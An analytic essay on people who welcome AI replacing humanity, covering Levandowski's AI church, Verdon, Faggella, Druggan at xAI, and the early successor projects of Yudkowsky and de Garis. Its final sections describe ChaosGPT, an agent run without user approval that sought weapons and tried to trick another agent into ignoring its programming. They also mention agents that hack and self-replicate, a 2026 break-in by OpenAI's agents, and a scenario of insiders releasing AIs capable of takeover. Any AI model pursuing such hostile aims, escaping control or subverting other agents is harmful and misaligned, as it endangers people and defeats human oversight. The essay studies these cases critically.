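Anthony Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car project and later sold a driverless truck company to Uber. In 2015 he registered a religious organisation in California called Way of the Future, which few people noticed until Wired published *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic congress, says the founding idea was that people with technical skills would build their own deity as an AI and worship it. They would also tell it that they had created it and expected some gratitude in return.

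The church told the American tax authorities that its purpose was to bring about a godhead based on AI, and its planned activities included research. Levandowski told Wired that he wanted control of the planet to pass peacefully from humans to something more intelligent, and that he hoped the machine would treat people as respected elders. Taken at face value, this is the aim at step 4, and it is more explicit than anything Sutton or Page is reported to have said.

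But the church did very little to pursue it. It budgeted for about $40,000 of income in 2017. It had no building and held no regular services, and there is no sign that it ever trained a model. Wendland says that it closed after five years and gave away its remaining money, which went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. TechCrunch's *Anthony Levandowski closes his Church of AI* (2021) put the sum at about $175,000, which is less than a senior AI engineer at a large company can earn in a year.

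The amount is informative because Levandowski could have spent much more. Google had paid him well over $100 million, and he knew how to hire engineers. While the church existed, he put his effort into driverless vehicles, which had customers. A sincere believer who thought an AI god was within reach might have put that effort into building one instead, so either he doubted that it was within reach or the church mattered less to him than the interviews suggested.

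Its closure is weaker evidence of a change of mind, because by 2020 he had other troubles. He was bankrupt after losing a dispute with Google, and a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, though President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. In November 2023 he told Bloomberg he was reviving the church. His main business by then was Pronto, which fits self-driving systems to trucks in quarries and mines. There is no sign that the revived church has built anything either.

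### Verdon's chips and Faggella's events

Of the people in the table, Guillaume Verdon makes the product that most closely fits his doctrine. He thinks the universe tends towards more intelligence and that people should help it do so, and his company, Extropic, makes hardware for AI. According to Vox, Extropic aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Its investors include Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who once put "e/acc" in his social media profile.

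An AI that generates pictures has to draw samples from a probability distribution. Ordinary processors do this by arithmetic, but Extropic builds chips in which electrical noise makes each bit flicker between 0 and 1. The probability that a bit shows a 1 is 1/(1 + e^−*h*), where *h* is the sum of the signals reaching it. The bit shows a 1 half the time when *h* is 0 and about 88 percent of the time when *h* is 2. Many linked bits respond to their neighbours and settle into patterns that a program can read as samples. In October 2025 the company released a prototype and reported that, in simulations, its design needed about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor to generate small pictures of clothing.

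If the method works for large models, it will make AI cheaper for everyone, including safety researchers. A chip maker doesn't train or release frontier models, so "ordinary safety practice" hardly applies to it, and Verdon belongs on step 2 only in the loose sense that he works on capability. He opposes efforts to slow AI down, but so do many people in the chip business who have never thought about whether the universe has a purpose, and a financial interest in cheaper computing is enough reason to oppose them.

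Dan Faggella does not build AI. He runs Emerj, a market research company, and promotes his idea through interviews, essays and events. In June 2025, three months before the New York symposium, he held an event in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, treats the event as a sign of how popular the idea of replacing humans has become in Silicon Valley.

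Faggella has also argued for years that governments should coordinate on AGI instead of racing. This follows from his view, since a company hurrying to beat its rivals is likely to build an AI that isn't "worthy". His position on governance is therefore closer to that of many AI safety campaigners than to Verdon's. He would disagree with the campaigners once an AI passed his test for worthiness. Until then, a law that slowed AGI down would serve his goals, since a hostile AI built next year would probably ruin them.

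### Michael Druggan and xAI

One man, Michael Druggan, did lose his job over the belief. In July 2025, while working at Musk's AI company xAI, he wrote on X that it was fine for humanity to pass the torch to a more intelligent species. When another user replied that they would prefer their child to live, he answered "Selfish tbh". He later said that he did not see extinction as good in itself and that in his ideal future people would live peacefully alongside superintelligence. But he thought superintelligence was valuable enough to justify the risk.

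Soon after the exchange, Druggan announced that he no longer worked at xAI. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) quotes his explanation: "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". Musk attributed the departure to philosophical disagreements. Neither man described how it happened, but their statements together make a dismissal much more likely than a resignation. Neither mentioned any problem with Druggan's work.

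The employee embarrassed xAI in public. There is no evidence that he had treated a safety test differently from his colleagues, although the case is sometimes told as if xAI had caught a saboteur. His posts are more informative than the usual podcast remark because he lost his job over them, but it is unclear whether he knew he would. He called a parent selfish on his employer's own social network, so he probably wasn't weighing the consequences very carefully.

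Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, two months after Druggan left, for complaining repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. He says he was fired shortly before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on the subject. If his claims are true, Druggan's exit is poor evidence that xAI protects humanity from successionists, since the company also fired an engineer for wanting more caution.

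xAI's safety record raises a harder question about Musk himself. One former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, and added that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, reports that xAI's former safety team had left and that Musk called such teams powerless and useful only for reassuring outsiders. He also concludes from Musk's remarks that Musk no longer cares much whether humans survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

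If Mowshowitz has read Musk correctly, Musk resembles the founder in the invented case for step 3 more closely than anyone in the table does. But step 3 covers only neglect caused by successionism, and Musk's reported reasons for neglecting safety are that safety teams are for show and that restrictions are censorship. Someone devoted to human survival could hold both opinions, however unwisely. xAI's written policy, as Chin and colleagues describe it, treats loss of control as one of the two main kinds of AI risk and includes plans to measure how prone its models are to deceive and flatter. The evidence supports a charge of neglect but not the claim that successionism caused it, and Musk's growing acceptance of succession may have come afterwards.

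### Is capability work already the act?

Landymore compares the successionists' talk about the cosmos to an argument over the mechanics of a fantasy world, with no real bearing on the present. Other critics disagree, arguing that people who accept human extinction and speed up AI at a large company are already doing what the belief recommends, so looking for a secret laboratory is a mistake.

Torres bases the argument on results. In the survey relayed by Naked Capitalism, Torres distinguishes people who want the species replaced from "extinction neutralists", who think it hardly matters whether humans survive once posthumans arrive. Torres also describes Sam Altman there as a major reason the race to AGI began. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres extends the charge to transhumanists and accelerationists who would indignantly reject the label "pro-extinctionist".

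Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group, and has advised xAI, which competes with the companies he criticises. He calls the problem an insider threat. He worries less about accelerationists such as Verdon than about utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AIs could be happier than people and far more numerous, a utilitarian might accept a risk of human extinction to create them. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch that about 5 percent of AI professionals would embrace human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10 percent are comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior.

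In his example of how this could go wrong, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Some utilitarians at an AI company think AIs would govern better and regard the vote as a disastrous waste of future happiness. They release AIs capable of taking control, knowing that humans might eventually die out as a result. That would be step 4, carried out by people who already had access to the company's systems.

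The evidence for this is weaker than the story suggests. Hendrycks lists friendships, marriages and shared houses that connect Anthropic's leaders with effective altruism, but grants that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. He gives no example of an employee who has worked differently because of the belief. His estimates of how common the belief is come from one researcher's judgement, and being "comfortable" with extinction means only accepting it. A utilitarian who wants a universe full of happy minds, not paperclips, also has a strong reason to do alignment work.

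A deeper difficulty with the argument from results is that people who regard extinction as a catastrophe do the same work. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, collects some of their statements. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". If speeding up AI counts as acting on successionism whatever the motive, then Legg has acted on it more effectively than Faggella ever will, and the belief no longer helps explain the behavior. The whole race may be reckless, but that would be a reason to regulate AI companies rather than to look into what their employees believe.

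A nurse who privately hopes a patient will die, but gives every drug correctly and on time, has not acted on that hope. But if the treatment is experimental and nobody knows whether it kills, the trial depends on nurses who report bad signs early, and a nurse who wouldn't mind a death might wait another day. AI companies are more like the experimental trial. Their safety practice relies on employees who notice something odd in a test and insist on a delay, and a successionist could contribute to a disaster just by not insisting. This is the strongest part of Hendrycks's case, and it implies that successionists will differ from their colleagues at particular moments, even if their daily work looks the same.

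A person's influence on the pace of AI also depends on their rank. If a junior engineer quits, the company hires another, and the pace hardly changes. A chief executive who decides to buy a laboratory or cancel a release can't be replaced in the same way. "Speeding up AI" therefore describes the company better than it describes most of its employees, though it can be a personal act for someone in Page's old position.

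### Whether believers work differently

There is some hearsay that the belief changes how people live. Jaron Lanier told Vox, in an interview that Torres quotes, that he meets AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out, and that some of them don't want a "bio baby" in case it attaches them to the biological world. Giving up children for a doctrine would be a large sacrifice. But Lanier is a critic reporting on people he doesn't name, and people who already don't want children may like having a grand reason. Even a sincere case would show only that the belief affects someone's private life, not that he treats a safety test any differently.

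At the other end of the range of opinion, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 because he thought his company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Believers in succession don't resign for that reason, but neither do most of their worried colleagues, so an observer can infer almost nothing about a researcher's beliefs from their staying.

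It would help to find a decision that ordinary motives fail to explain. Newport proposes one in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could give up their long-running AI agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, and guesses that they persist because leaders and staff hope to summon a digital deity. He is right to consider what the companies would do without the belief, but his premise is doubtful, because companies sell such agents to customers who want whole tasks done, and investors expect that market to grow. The faith he describes is also that superintelligence will save people, which is different from wanting it to replace them.

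A proper test would compare believers with similar employees in similar jobs at the same company. The useful records come from situations where caution has a downside, and show who reported a worrying test result that would delay a release, who asked for an exemption from a safety review, and who argued against adding a monitor. An outside body could collect anonymous answers about succession and match them to these records using code numbers, so that the employer never learned who believed what. Without that protection, few employees would answer honestly, especially after what happened to Druggan.

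Even then, small differences would be hard to detect. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2 percent of ordinary employees dodge a safety review in a given year and 4 percent of believers do, and that believers make up 5 percent of the staff, so that each has 19 colleagues without the belief. For an 80 percent chance of finding the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the number of believers in the study has to be about

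*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)/19] / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* is the believers' rate, *q* is everyone else's, and 7.84 reflects the two chosen levels of certainty. That comes to roughly 770 believers, in a workforce of more than 15,000. If believers dodged reviews at a rate of 30 percent, about 20 of them would be enough, in a company of some 400 people. A study at a single laboratory could therefore rule out the idea that believers are routinely sabotaging safety, but it would probably miss a mild carelessness that doubled the rate of lapses.

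Court cases may produce evidence sooner than surveys do. Kim's lawsuit could bring out internal messages about why xAI made its safety decisions. A message in which a manager waived a test on the grounds that humans don't deserve to hold back a better mind would show that successionism influenced that manager's decision. Messages about deadlines and costs would be evidence against a successionist motive. No public document showing such a motive has turned up so far.

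### Who is missing from the table

The table has a serious sampling flaw, because it includes only people who said something memorable or whose remarks at a party were repeated. It leaves out anyone who holds the same view but keeps quiet, and anyone who is secretly acting on it. Faggella makes part of his living by talking, and Sutton, as a professor, is free to say what he likes. They may be a poor guide to how an engineer would behave who shares their opinion but has a mortgage to pay and is bound by a confidentiality agreement.

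Some believers may stay silent because they have something to hide, and others because the belief matters little to them. Hendrycks expects accelerationists at AI companies to keep quiet to protect their jobs, which would make silence common even among people with no plans to act on their beliefs. Druggan's departure has presumably made the sample worse, because employees who might once have posted such a thought now have a good reason not to.

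The sample would be too small even without this bias. If the six men were a random sample of successionists, and a share *x* of all successionists had reached step 4, the chance that none of the six had done so would be (1 − *x*)⁶, which stays above 5 percent until *x* passes about 39 percent. Even if none of the six had reached that step, the table could not rule out that a third of successionists were building hostile AI, implausible as that sounds. The table also omits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis, researchers who once set out to build a successor.

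## Two people who set out to build a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis went further than Sutton, Page or Levandowski, because each announced that he meant to create something greater than humanity and then built his career around it. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky planned an AI that would improve itself, and he helped found an institute to build it. De Garis spent the same years in Japan working on a machine for evolving artificial brains. For a time both men accepted that people might die as a result of their work, though neither wanted that.

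Yudkowsky has since become the best-known opponent of building what he once planned to build. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky has warned for decades that an AI might exceed human abilities and kill everyone. Yudkowsky's earlier views survive because he posted them on public web pages and mailing lists, and in 2008 he criticized them harshly in a series of essays.

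### What a superintelligence would owe people

At 17, Yudkowsky announced an essay in a mailing-list message, *Sites* (1996). The essay gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors". He was claiming that humanity has a duty to do this, although "become" allows for the successors to be enhanced humans.

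His 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument he had used in 1997. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero, and nothing anyone does can be a mistake. So if *p* is the probability that life is meaningless, the expected value of an action *A* is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*A*).

As long as *p* is less than 1, it cannot change which of two actions is better, so a rational person can act as if life had a meaning. Humans have failed to work out what that meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity must think either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right.

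He later saw that he had been wrong to assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be compelled to do what is right. Human lives might matter a great deal to humans even if no chain of logic could make a machine care about them. An example with invented numbers shows how much this possibility weakens the case for building a superintelligence. Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that life is meaningless, a 45 percent chance that a superintelligence would discover true morality and obey it, and a 10 percent chance that it would be indifferent to everything people value. If building it is worth 100 if it turns out moral and −1,000 if it turns out indifferent, the expected value is 45 − 100 = −55, so nobody should build it.

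Yudkowsky at first assumed that a moral superintelligence would let him live. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that such minds would be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He said he could accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his dedication would hardly change whether the probabilities in question were 0 or 90 percent.

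Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, argued that humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and admitted he had no idea of the answers. He thought a superintelligence would owe people whatever morality turned out to require, and that this might be nothing.

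He also opposed what researchers now call alignment. He held that moral questions are questions of truth, so a mind would lose its arbitrary goals and keep its logical ones as it grew more intelligent. He warned that programming human goals into an AI was "incredibly dangerous" and that nobody should try it. A developer who followed that advice would be on step 3 of the scale of acts. The plan as a whole had the aim of step 4, which is to create a mind that nobody controls and that decides for itself whether people live.

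But Yudkowsky did not want a hostile AI. He expected a mind *better* than people, and one that killed everybody for no good reason would have defeated his purpose. His acceptance of extinction depended on a factual belief about how intelligence and morality are connected, and he later gave up that belief.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom and could in theory copy themselves. In the "grey goo" scenario, runaway copies consume everything on Earth. In late 1998 he told Billy Brown, who took part in the same online discussions, that he wanted AI quickly "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He said he couldn't even try to slow them down, because that would only put the technology in Saddam Hussein's hands. He added that he would trust an AI over any human.

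Brown replied that even a fairly specialised nanotechnological assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the others. He also did not trust any single being with unlimited power, and preferred a Singularity brought about by many people of roughly equal strength who could restrain one another.

Early in 1999 Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. Even his most optimistic date for the AI, 2006, came after his earliest date for the war, 2003. He put humanity's chance of surviving at no more than 30 percent, and gave this as the reason he was "not being picky" about the kind of Singularity he would accept. In the same message he wrote that, from an altruistic point of view, he did not care whether the Singularity came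 now or in ten thousand years. He was in a hurry only because he thought waiting was dangerous, and someone who believed his figures could favour a reckless AI project while wanting people to live.

Brown's side of that argument has held up better. No such war had broken out by the end of 2015, so the forecast that seemed to justify the gamble was wrong.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed to build a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each gain in intelligence helps it make its own code more efficient, which brings a further gain. The process would stall if each gain led to another only half as large, because the total would come to just twice the first gain (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), but it would keep going if each gain led to another at least as large.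 He had called the threshold for this continued growth the Transcend Point. A handful of people could hope to create a superintelligence because they would only have to get a program as far as that threshold.

Volunteers would write a shared AI architecture as open-source software. Businesses would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and an industry would grow up around it. Finally, the project would run what he called the Last Program on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit institute would coordinate the work, with one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff once it found a major sponsor.

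He also planned for opposition. He wanted supercomputer vendors who either believed in the project or would "turn a blind eye" when the time came. If governments imposed awkward rules, the programmers should be ready to move to Australia or China or, in the worst case, to go underground and submit their code anonymously. These passages are better evidence of intent than the remark about spare atoms, because someone who only enjoyed shocking people would not need plans to move the work abroad. He was also writing for people he hoped to recruit, so he had reason to tell them what he really planned. Yet he plainly did not want mass deaths. He thought a war that killed billions would probably be "at least a partial failure", a chilling use of "partial", but he hoped that most people would live to share in the Singularity.

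The engineering was much less developed than the strategy. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare, a programming language he thought the project would need, but no finalised design. He described Chrystalyn, the first AI in the sequence, as "simply an idea".

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky founded it with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who supplied the start-up money. By then Yudkowsky thought he could build a seed AI with fewer resources, so the Institute dropped the plan for an open-source industry in favour of a private research team. In October 2000 the Institute guessed on its website that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. It also promised that an AI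 of its design would be friendly to humanity.

When the Institute obtained charity status, Yudkowsky described its work, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, as the analysis of seed AI, "goal architectures for benevolence" and the Singularity. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), the Institute launched Flare as an open-source project on 23 July 2001 and later abandoned it to concentrate on making AI friendly. In 2002 it published *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper on how minds work. *SIAI*, a review of the Institute's tax filings, found that its grants from 2002 to 2004 all went to Yudkowsky for work on AI, so its research in those years seems to have depended largely on him. The Institute never built a seed AI. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency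 and Financials*.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls realising that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. His own theory gave this preference no weight, but people who held it would have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wish, and he hated the idea of humans fighting over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and probably did not want to die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should never have reason to regret it, so he began to work out what fallback morality a programmer could write into an AI.

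By 2001 Yudkowsky had named the fallback Friendly AI and described it as a contingency plan. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that he thought would produce a benevolent AI. His later essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* is harsh about this period. Having a fallback let him admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, without ever facing the whole mistake. It also let him keep his strategy. He gave up the open-source crash programme but still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money.

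Yudkowsky took the decisive step in 2002, partly because of a science fiction story. While writing *Levels of Organization*, he had been contrasting blind natural selection with human intelligence, which looks ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his AI design stayed too close to the human mind, and Yudkowsky brushed the question off. Then, as he tells it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he tried to write a story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes although it neither evolved nor thought. This third example helped him see that all three were optimization processes, which narrow the future to a small range of possibilities.

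That definition does not include right and wrong. A powerful optimizer will steer towards whatever outcomes it is designed to rank highest, and with a different ranking it would steer just as well towards paperclips. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have pointlessly wiped out the human species and turned everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably a machine told to pursue an unknown ultimate purpose would keep gathering the means to achieve it without ever finding out what it was.

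In late 2002 Yudkowsky decided he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how hard this was in a field where people respect working programs or, failing that, promises to write them once the money arrives. The change lasted, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he tried to specify what a Friendly AI should aim at (Yudkowsky, 2004). In a mailing-list message that December, he called his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake (Yudkowsky, 2004).

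Most of these dates come from his recollections several years later, and he admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years. Another participant thought much of it had happened about a year earlier. Documents from the time do support the outline. The messages of 1998 are as stark as anything in the retrospectives, and the Institute was promising friendliness on its website by October 2000, so the turn must have begun by then.

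He had learned something about how minds work, and he still had hopes for superintelligence afterward. Others who welcome a successor only because they expect it to be good may be open to the same evidence. But changing his mind took him about six years, and he was unusually willing to question his own views.

### De Garis and the CAM-Brain Machine

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, did not expect the successor to be good. He used the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for godlike machines that might be trillions of times more capable than people. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, he predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would go to war to prevent it. He predicted that billions of people would die. He counted himself a Cosmist but said he was raising the alarm because he also had a Terran side.

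He thought that artilects might treat people as people treat mosquitoes, and that no designer could guarantee they wouldn't, because nobody can predict how anything so complex will behave. The only way to remove the risk, he thought, was never to build them. But he wrote that the prospect of creating such beings filled him with religious awe and drove him to continue "despite the possible horrible negative consequences".

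From 1993 to 2000 he worked at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto funded by the Japanese government and telecommunications companies. He wanted to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Nobody could design a network that large by hand, so he proposed evolving small modules and joining them together.

Each module was a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824. A cell could be empty or hold a neuron, a piece of an axon (which carries signals away from a neuron) or a piece of a dendrite (which carries signals to one). A string of bits, the module's "chromosome", contained the growth instructions for every cell, and axons and dendrites spread from the neurons through the cube to form a circuit. The system then sent signals through the circuit. A neuron fired when its excitatory inputs exceeded its inhibitory ones by a large enough margin. The system scored each circuit by how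 closely its output matched the desired one. It then copied the chromosomes of the best circuits, with random changes and exchanges between them, grew a new generation from the copies and repeated the process.

Ordinary computers of the 1990s did this slowly, so Michael Korkin's Colorado company, Genobyte, built the CAM-Brain Machine. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine", and a cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. The machine used 72 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits software can rearrange, to update many cells at once. Its designers expected it to evolve a module in about a second. Its memory could hold 64,640 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or about 74.5 million neurons. This was less than a tenth of de Garis's target and less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain, and the artificial neurons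 were far simpler than real ones.

ATR received its machine in 1999. De Garis wanted it to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, but it never did. The team reported evolving small circuits, mostly in software simulations. One computed "exclusive or", giving a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1, and another distinguished horizontal lines from random noise.

Deciding what each module should do and how to connect it to the others was a bigger obstacle than speed. Nobody knew how to break a kitten's abilities down into 64,640 modules. If an engineer could specify, evolve and connect one module every working day, or 250 a year, filling the machine would take almost 260 years. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected at the time that small size was not the reason neural models had failed to explain the mind, and this project's results support him.

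De Garis left in 2000 for Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, where he obtained about $1 million of public money. ATR closed his former laboratory in February 2001, and Starlab went bankrupt that June. He continued his brain-building work at Utah State University and then at two universities in China, and retired in 2010 without having built anything close to an artilect.

His work belongs on step 2, as capability research at established institutions. It would be a stretch to accuse him of neglecting alignment, since his robot kitten could not yet walk and had no goals to align. But in the long term he wanted to help create beings that nobody could control and that might exterminate humanity, which is the aim of step 4. Some of his talk of godlike machines may have been salesmanship, since it won him interviews and made a modest project sound historic. But he pursued artificial brains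 in four countries for most of two decades, which few people would do just for publicity.

### What stopped them

De Garis lost his funding twice, and Yudkowsky never had enough to start coding, but more money would not have made either plan work. Nobody in 2000 knew how to build a general intelligence, which is enough by itself to explain why neither man succeeded. With an unlimited budget, de Garis could have bought more modules that he had no idea how to connect, and Yudkowsky could have hired programmers for Chrystalyn, which did not yet have a design.

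The lack of money may have mattered to Yudkowsky in a different way. He spent 2001 and much of 2002 waiting to begin, and in that time he worked out why he shouldn't. A rich patron less interested in survival than Brian Atkins might have had him writing code before he reached that conclusion. The code would almost certainly have failed, but he would have been publicly committed to it, and by his own account he was already slow to abandon positions he had argued for in public.

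Only Yudkowsky changed his mind. De Garis had conceded from the start that artilects might kill everyone, so he learned nothing new from the argument that they would be dangerous. To stop him, someone would have had to persuade him that a godlike machine was not worth the risk to human lives. That is a question of values, which is much harder to settle with evidence.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky refuses to say that he almost destroyed the world, because that would flatter him. He also refuses to take comfort from having had no code to run, because he had intended to build the gun, load it and pull the trigger. That is a fair judgement of his character at the time, but anyone assessing the danger has to give the missing code more weight than he does. Before his reversal he had the purpose described in step 4, but he had only written, recruited and raised money, which are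 acts of step 1.

One of these two men abandoned his project on principle and the other did not. Both publicised their plans, so they are not a random sample of people with such plans. Even if they were, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who would change their minds would run from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The two cases do show that some sincere successionists do more than talk, since Yudkowsky wrote an operational plan and found a donor, and de Garis got a machine built. Neither man had a system capable of replacing anyone, so nobody knows whether he would have switched it on.

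## Looking for projects that openly aim at hostile AI

As of December 2026, no publicly known project had both a plan to displace or destroy humanity and an AI capable of making much progress towards it. ChaosGPT had the most hostile instructions. Someone ordered it to destroy humanity in 2023, but it mostly searched Google and posted on Twitter. OpenAI's AI agents carried out the most serious known break-in of 2026, but OpenAI had not wanted them to break into anything.

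### The test

To count as a positive finding, a project needs a stated aim, a real attempt and technical means that could matter. The builders themselves must say, in public or in papers that later come to light, that they mean to build hostile AI. They must also put time or money into achieving that aim, so a joke, an experiment or a product doesn't count. The means could matter if the AI could plausibly either keep running while people try to shut it down or do harm on a large scale.

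Every leading AI company would qualify without the first condition, and Levandowski's church would qualify without the second. Hugo de Garis would qualify without the third, even though his artificial brain never learned to control a robot kitten.

The third condition has become easier to meet. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes experiments in which publicly available models broke into other computers and copied themselves, and it warns that people with few resources may soon be able to deploy agents that do this. Surviving in an experiment is easier than surviving on the internet, where the computers' owners try to stop them. Still, nobody could have made a similar claim about the public models of 2023.

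| Candidate | Hostile aim? | Real attempt at it? | Means that could matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT (2023) | In its instructions | Probably not | No |
| "Total Purge" manifesto on Moltbook (2026) | In its text | No | No |
| Automaton, a self-funding agent (2026) | No, though it aims at independence | No | Unproven |
| Models misaligned for research | No | No | Sometimes |
| Models with refusals removed | No | No | Depends on the model |
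| Chatbots sold to criminals | No, the aim is profit | No | For fraud and hacking |
| OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 break-in | No | No | Yes |

### ChaosGPT

On 30 March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model work towards a goal without a person prompting every step. About a week later an unnamed user posted a video of a modified copy called ChaosGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality.

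A language model by itself only writes text in reply to text. Auto-GPT made it into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. The program sends the model its character, its goals, a list of commands it may use and notes on what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with its reasoning, a plan and a command, such as a web search.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the notes.
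4. The program sends everything back to the model and asks for the next command.

ChaosGPT ran in "continuous mode", which skips the usual step of having the user approve each command. Its creator wrote a few lines of hostile instructions rather than training a hostile model. The program sent those instructions to an ordinary OpenAI model over the internet, so OpenAI could have stopped it by closing an account.

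Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT then searched for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second AI agent to help with the research, but that agent replied that it was interested only in peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick the agent into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching Google. By the time Vice wrote about it, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets, one of them calling for the elimination of humanity, to an account with 19 followers. The Decoder adds that it planned to manipulate people only by legal means.

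It failed partly because its tools were so limited. It could read about nuclear bombs, but even a brilliant planner could not have obtained one or conquered the world with a search engine, some text files and a Twitter account. The models of 2023 were also poor at long tasks. They could process only a few pages of text at a time, so agents built on them often forgot what they had done and repeated it. Mistakes also accumulated. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the plan, a plan of 100 steps succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time.

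The user probably didn't expect or want ChaosGPT to succeed. A commenter in *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, thought it was obviously a joke because the Twitter account published the agent's secret reasoning. Someone who hoped the agent would succeed probably wouldn't have posted its plans on YouTube either. The user may have wanted attention, a laugh or a way to warn people. There is also no sign that the user thought AI deserved to inherit the Earth, as the five goals resemble those of a film villain. ChaosGPT's instructions belong on step 5 of the scale of acts, but its creator's conduct was closer to step 0.

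### Later imitators

The next burst of threats against humanity came from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People could watch but were not supposed to post. Within days, an agent called "Evil" published "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called humans a failure and demanded their extinction. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* reports that the manifesto received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and that another agent mocked it.

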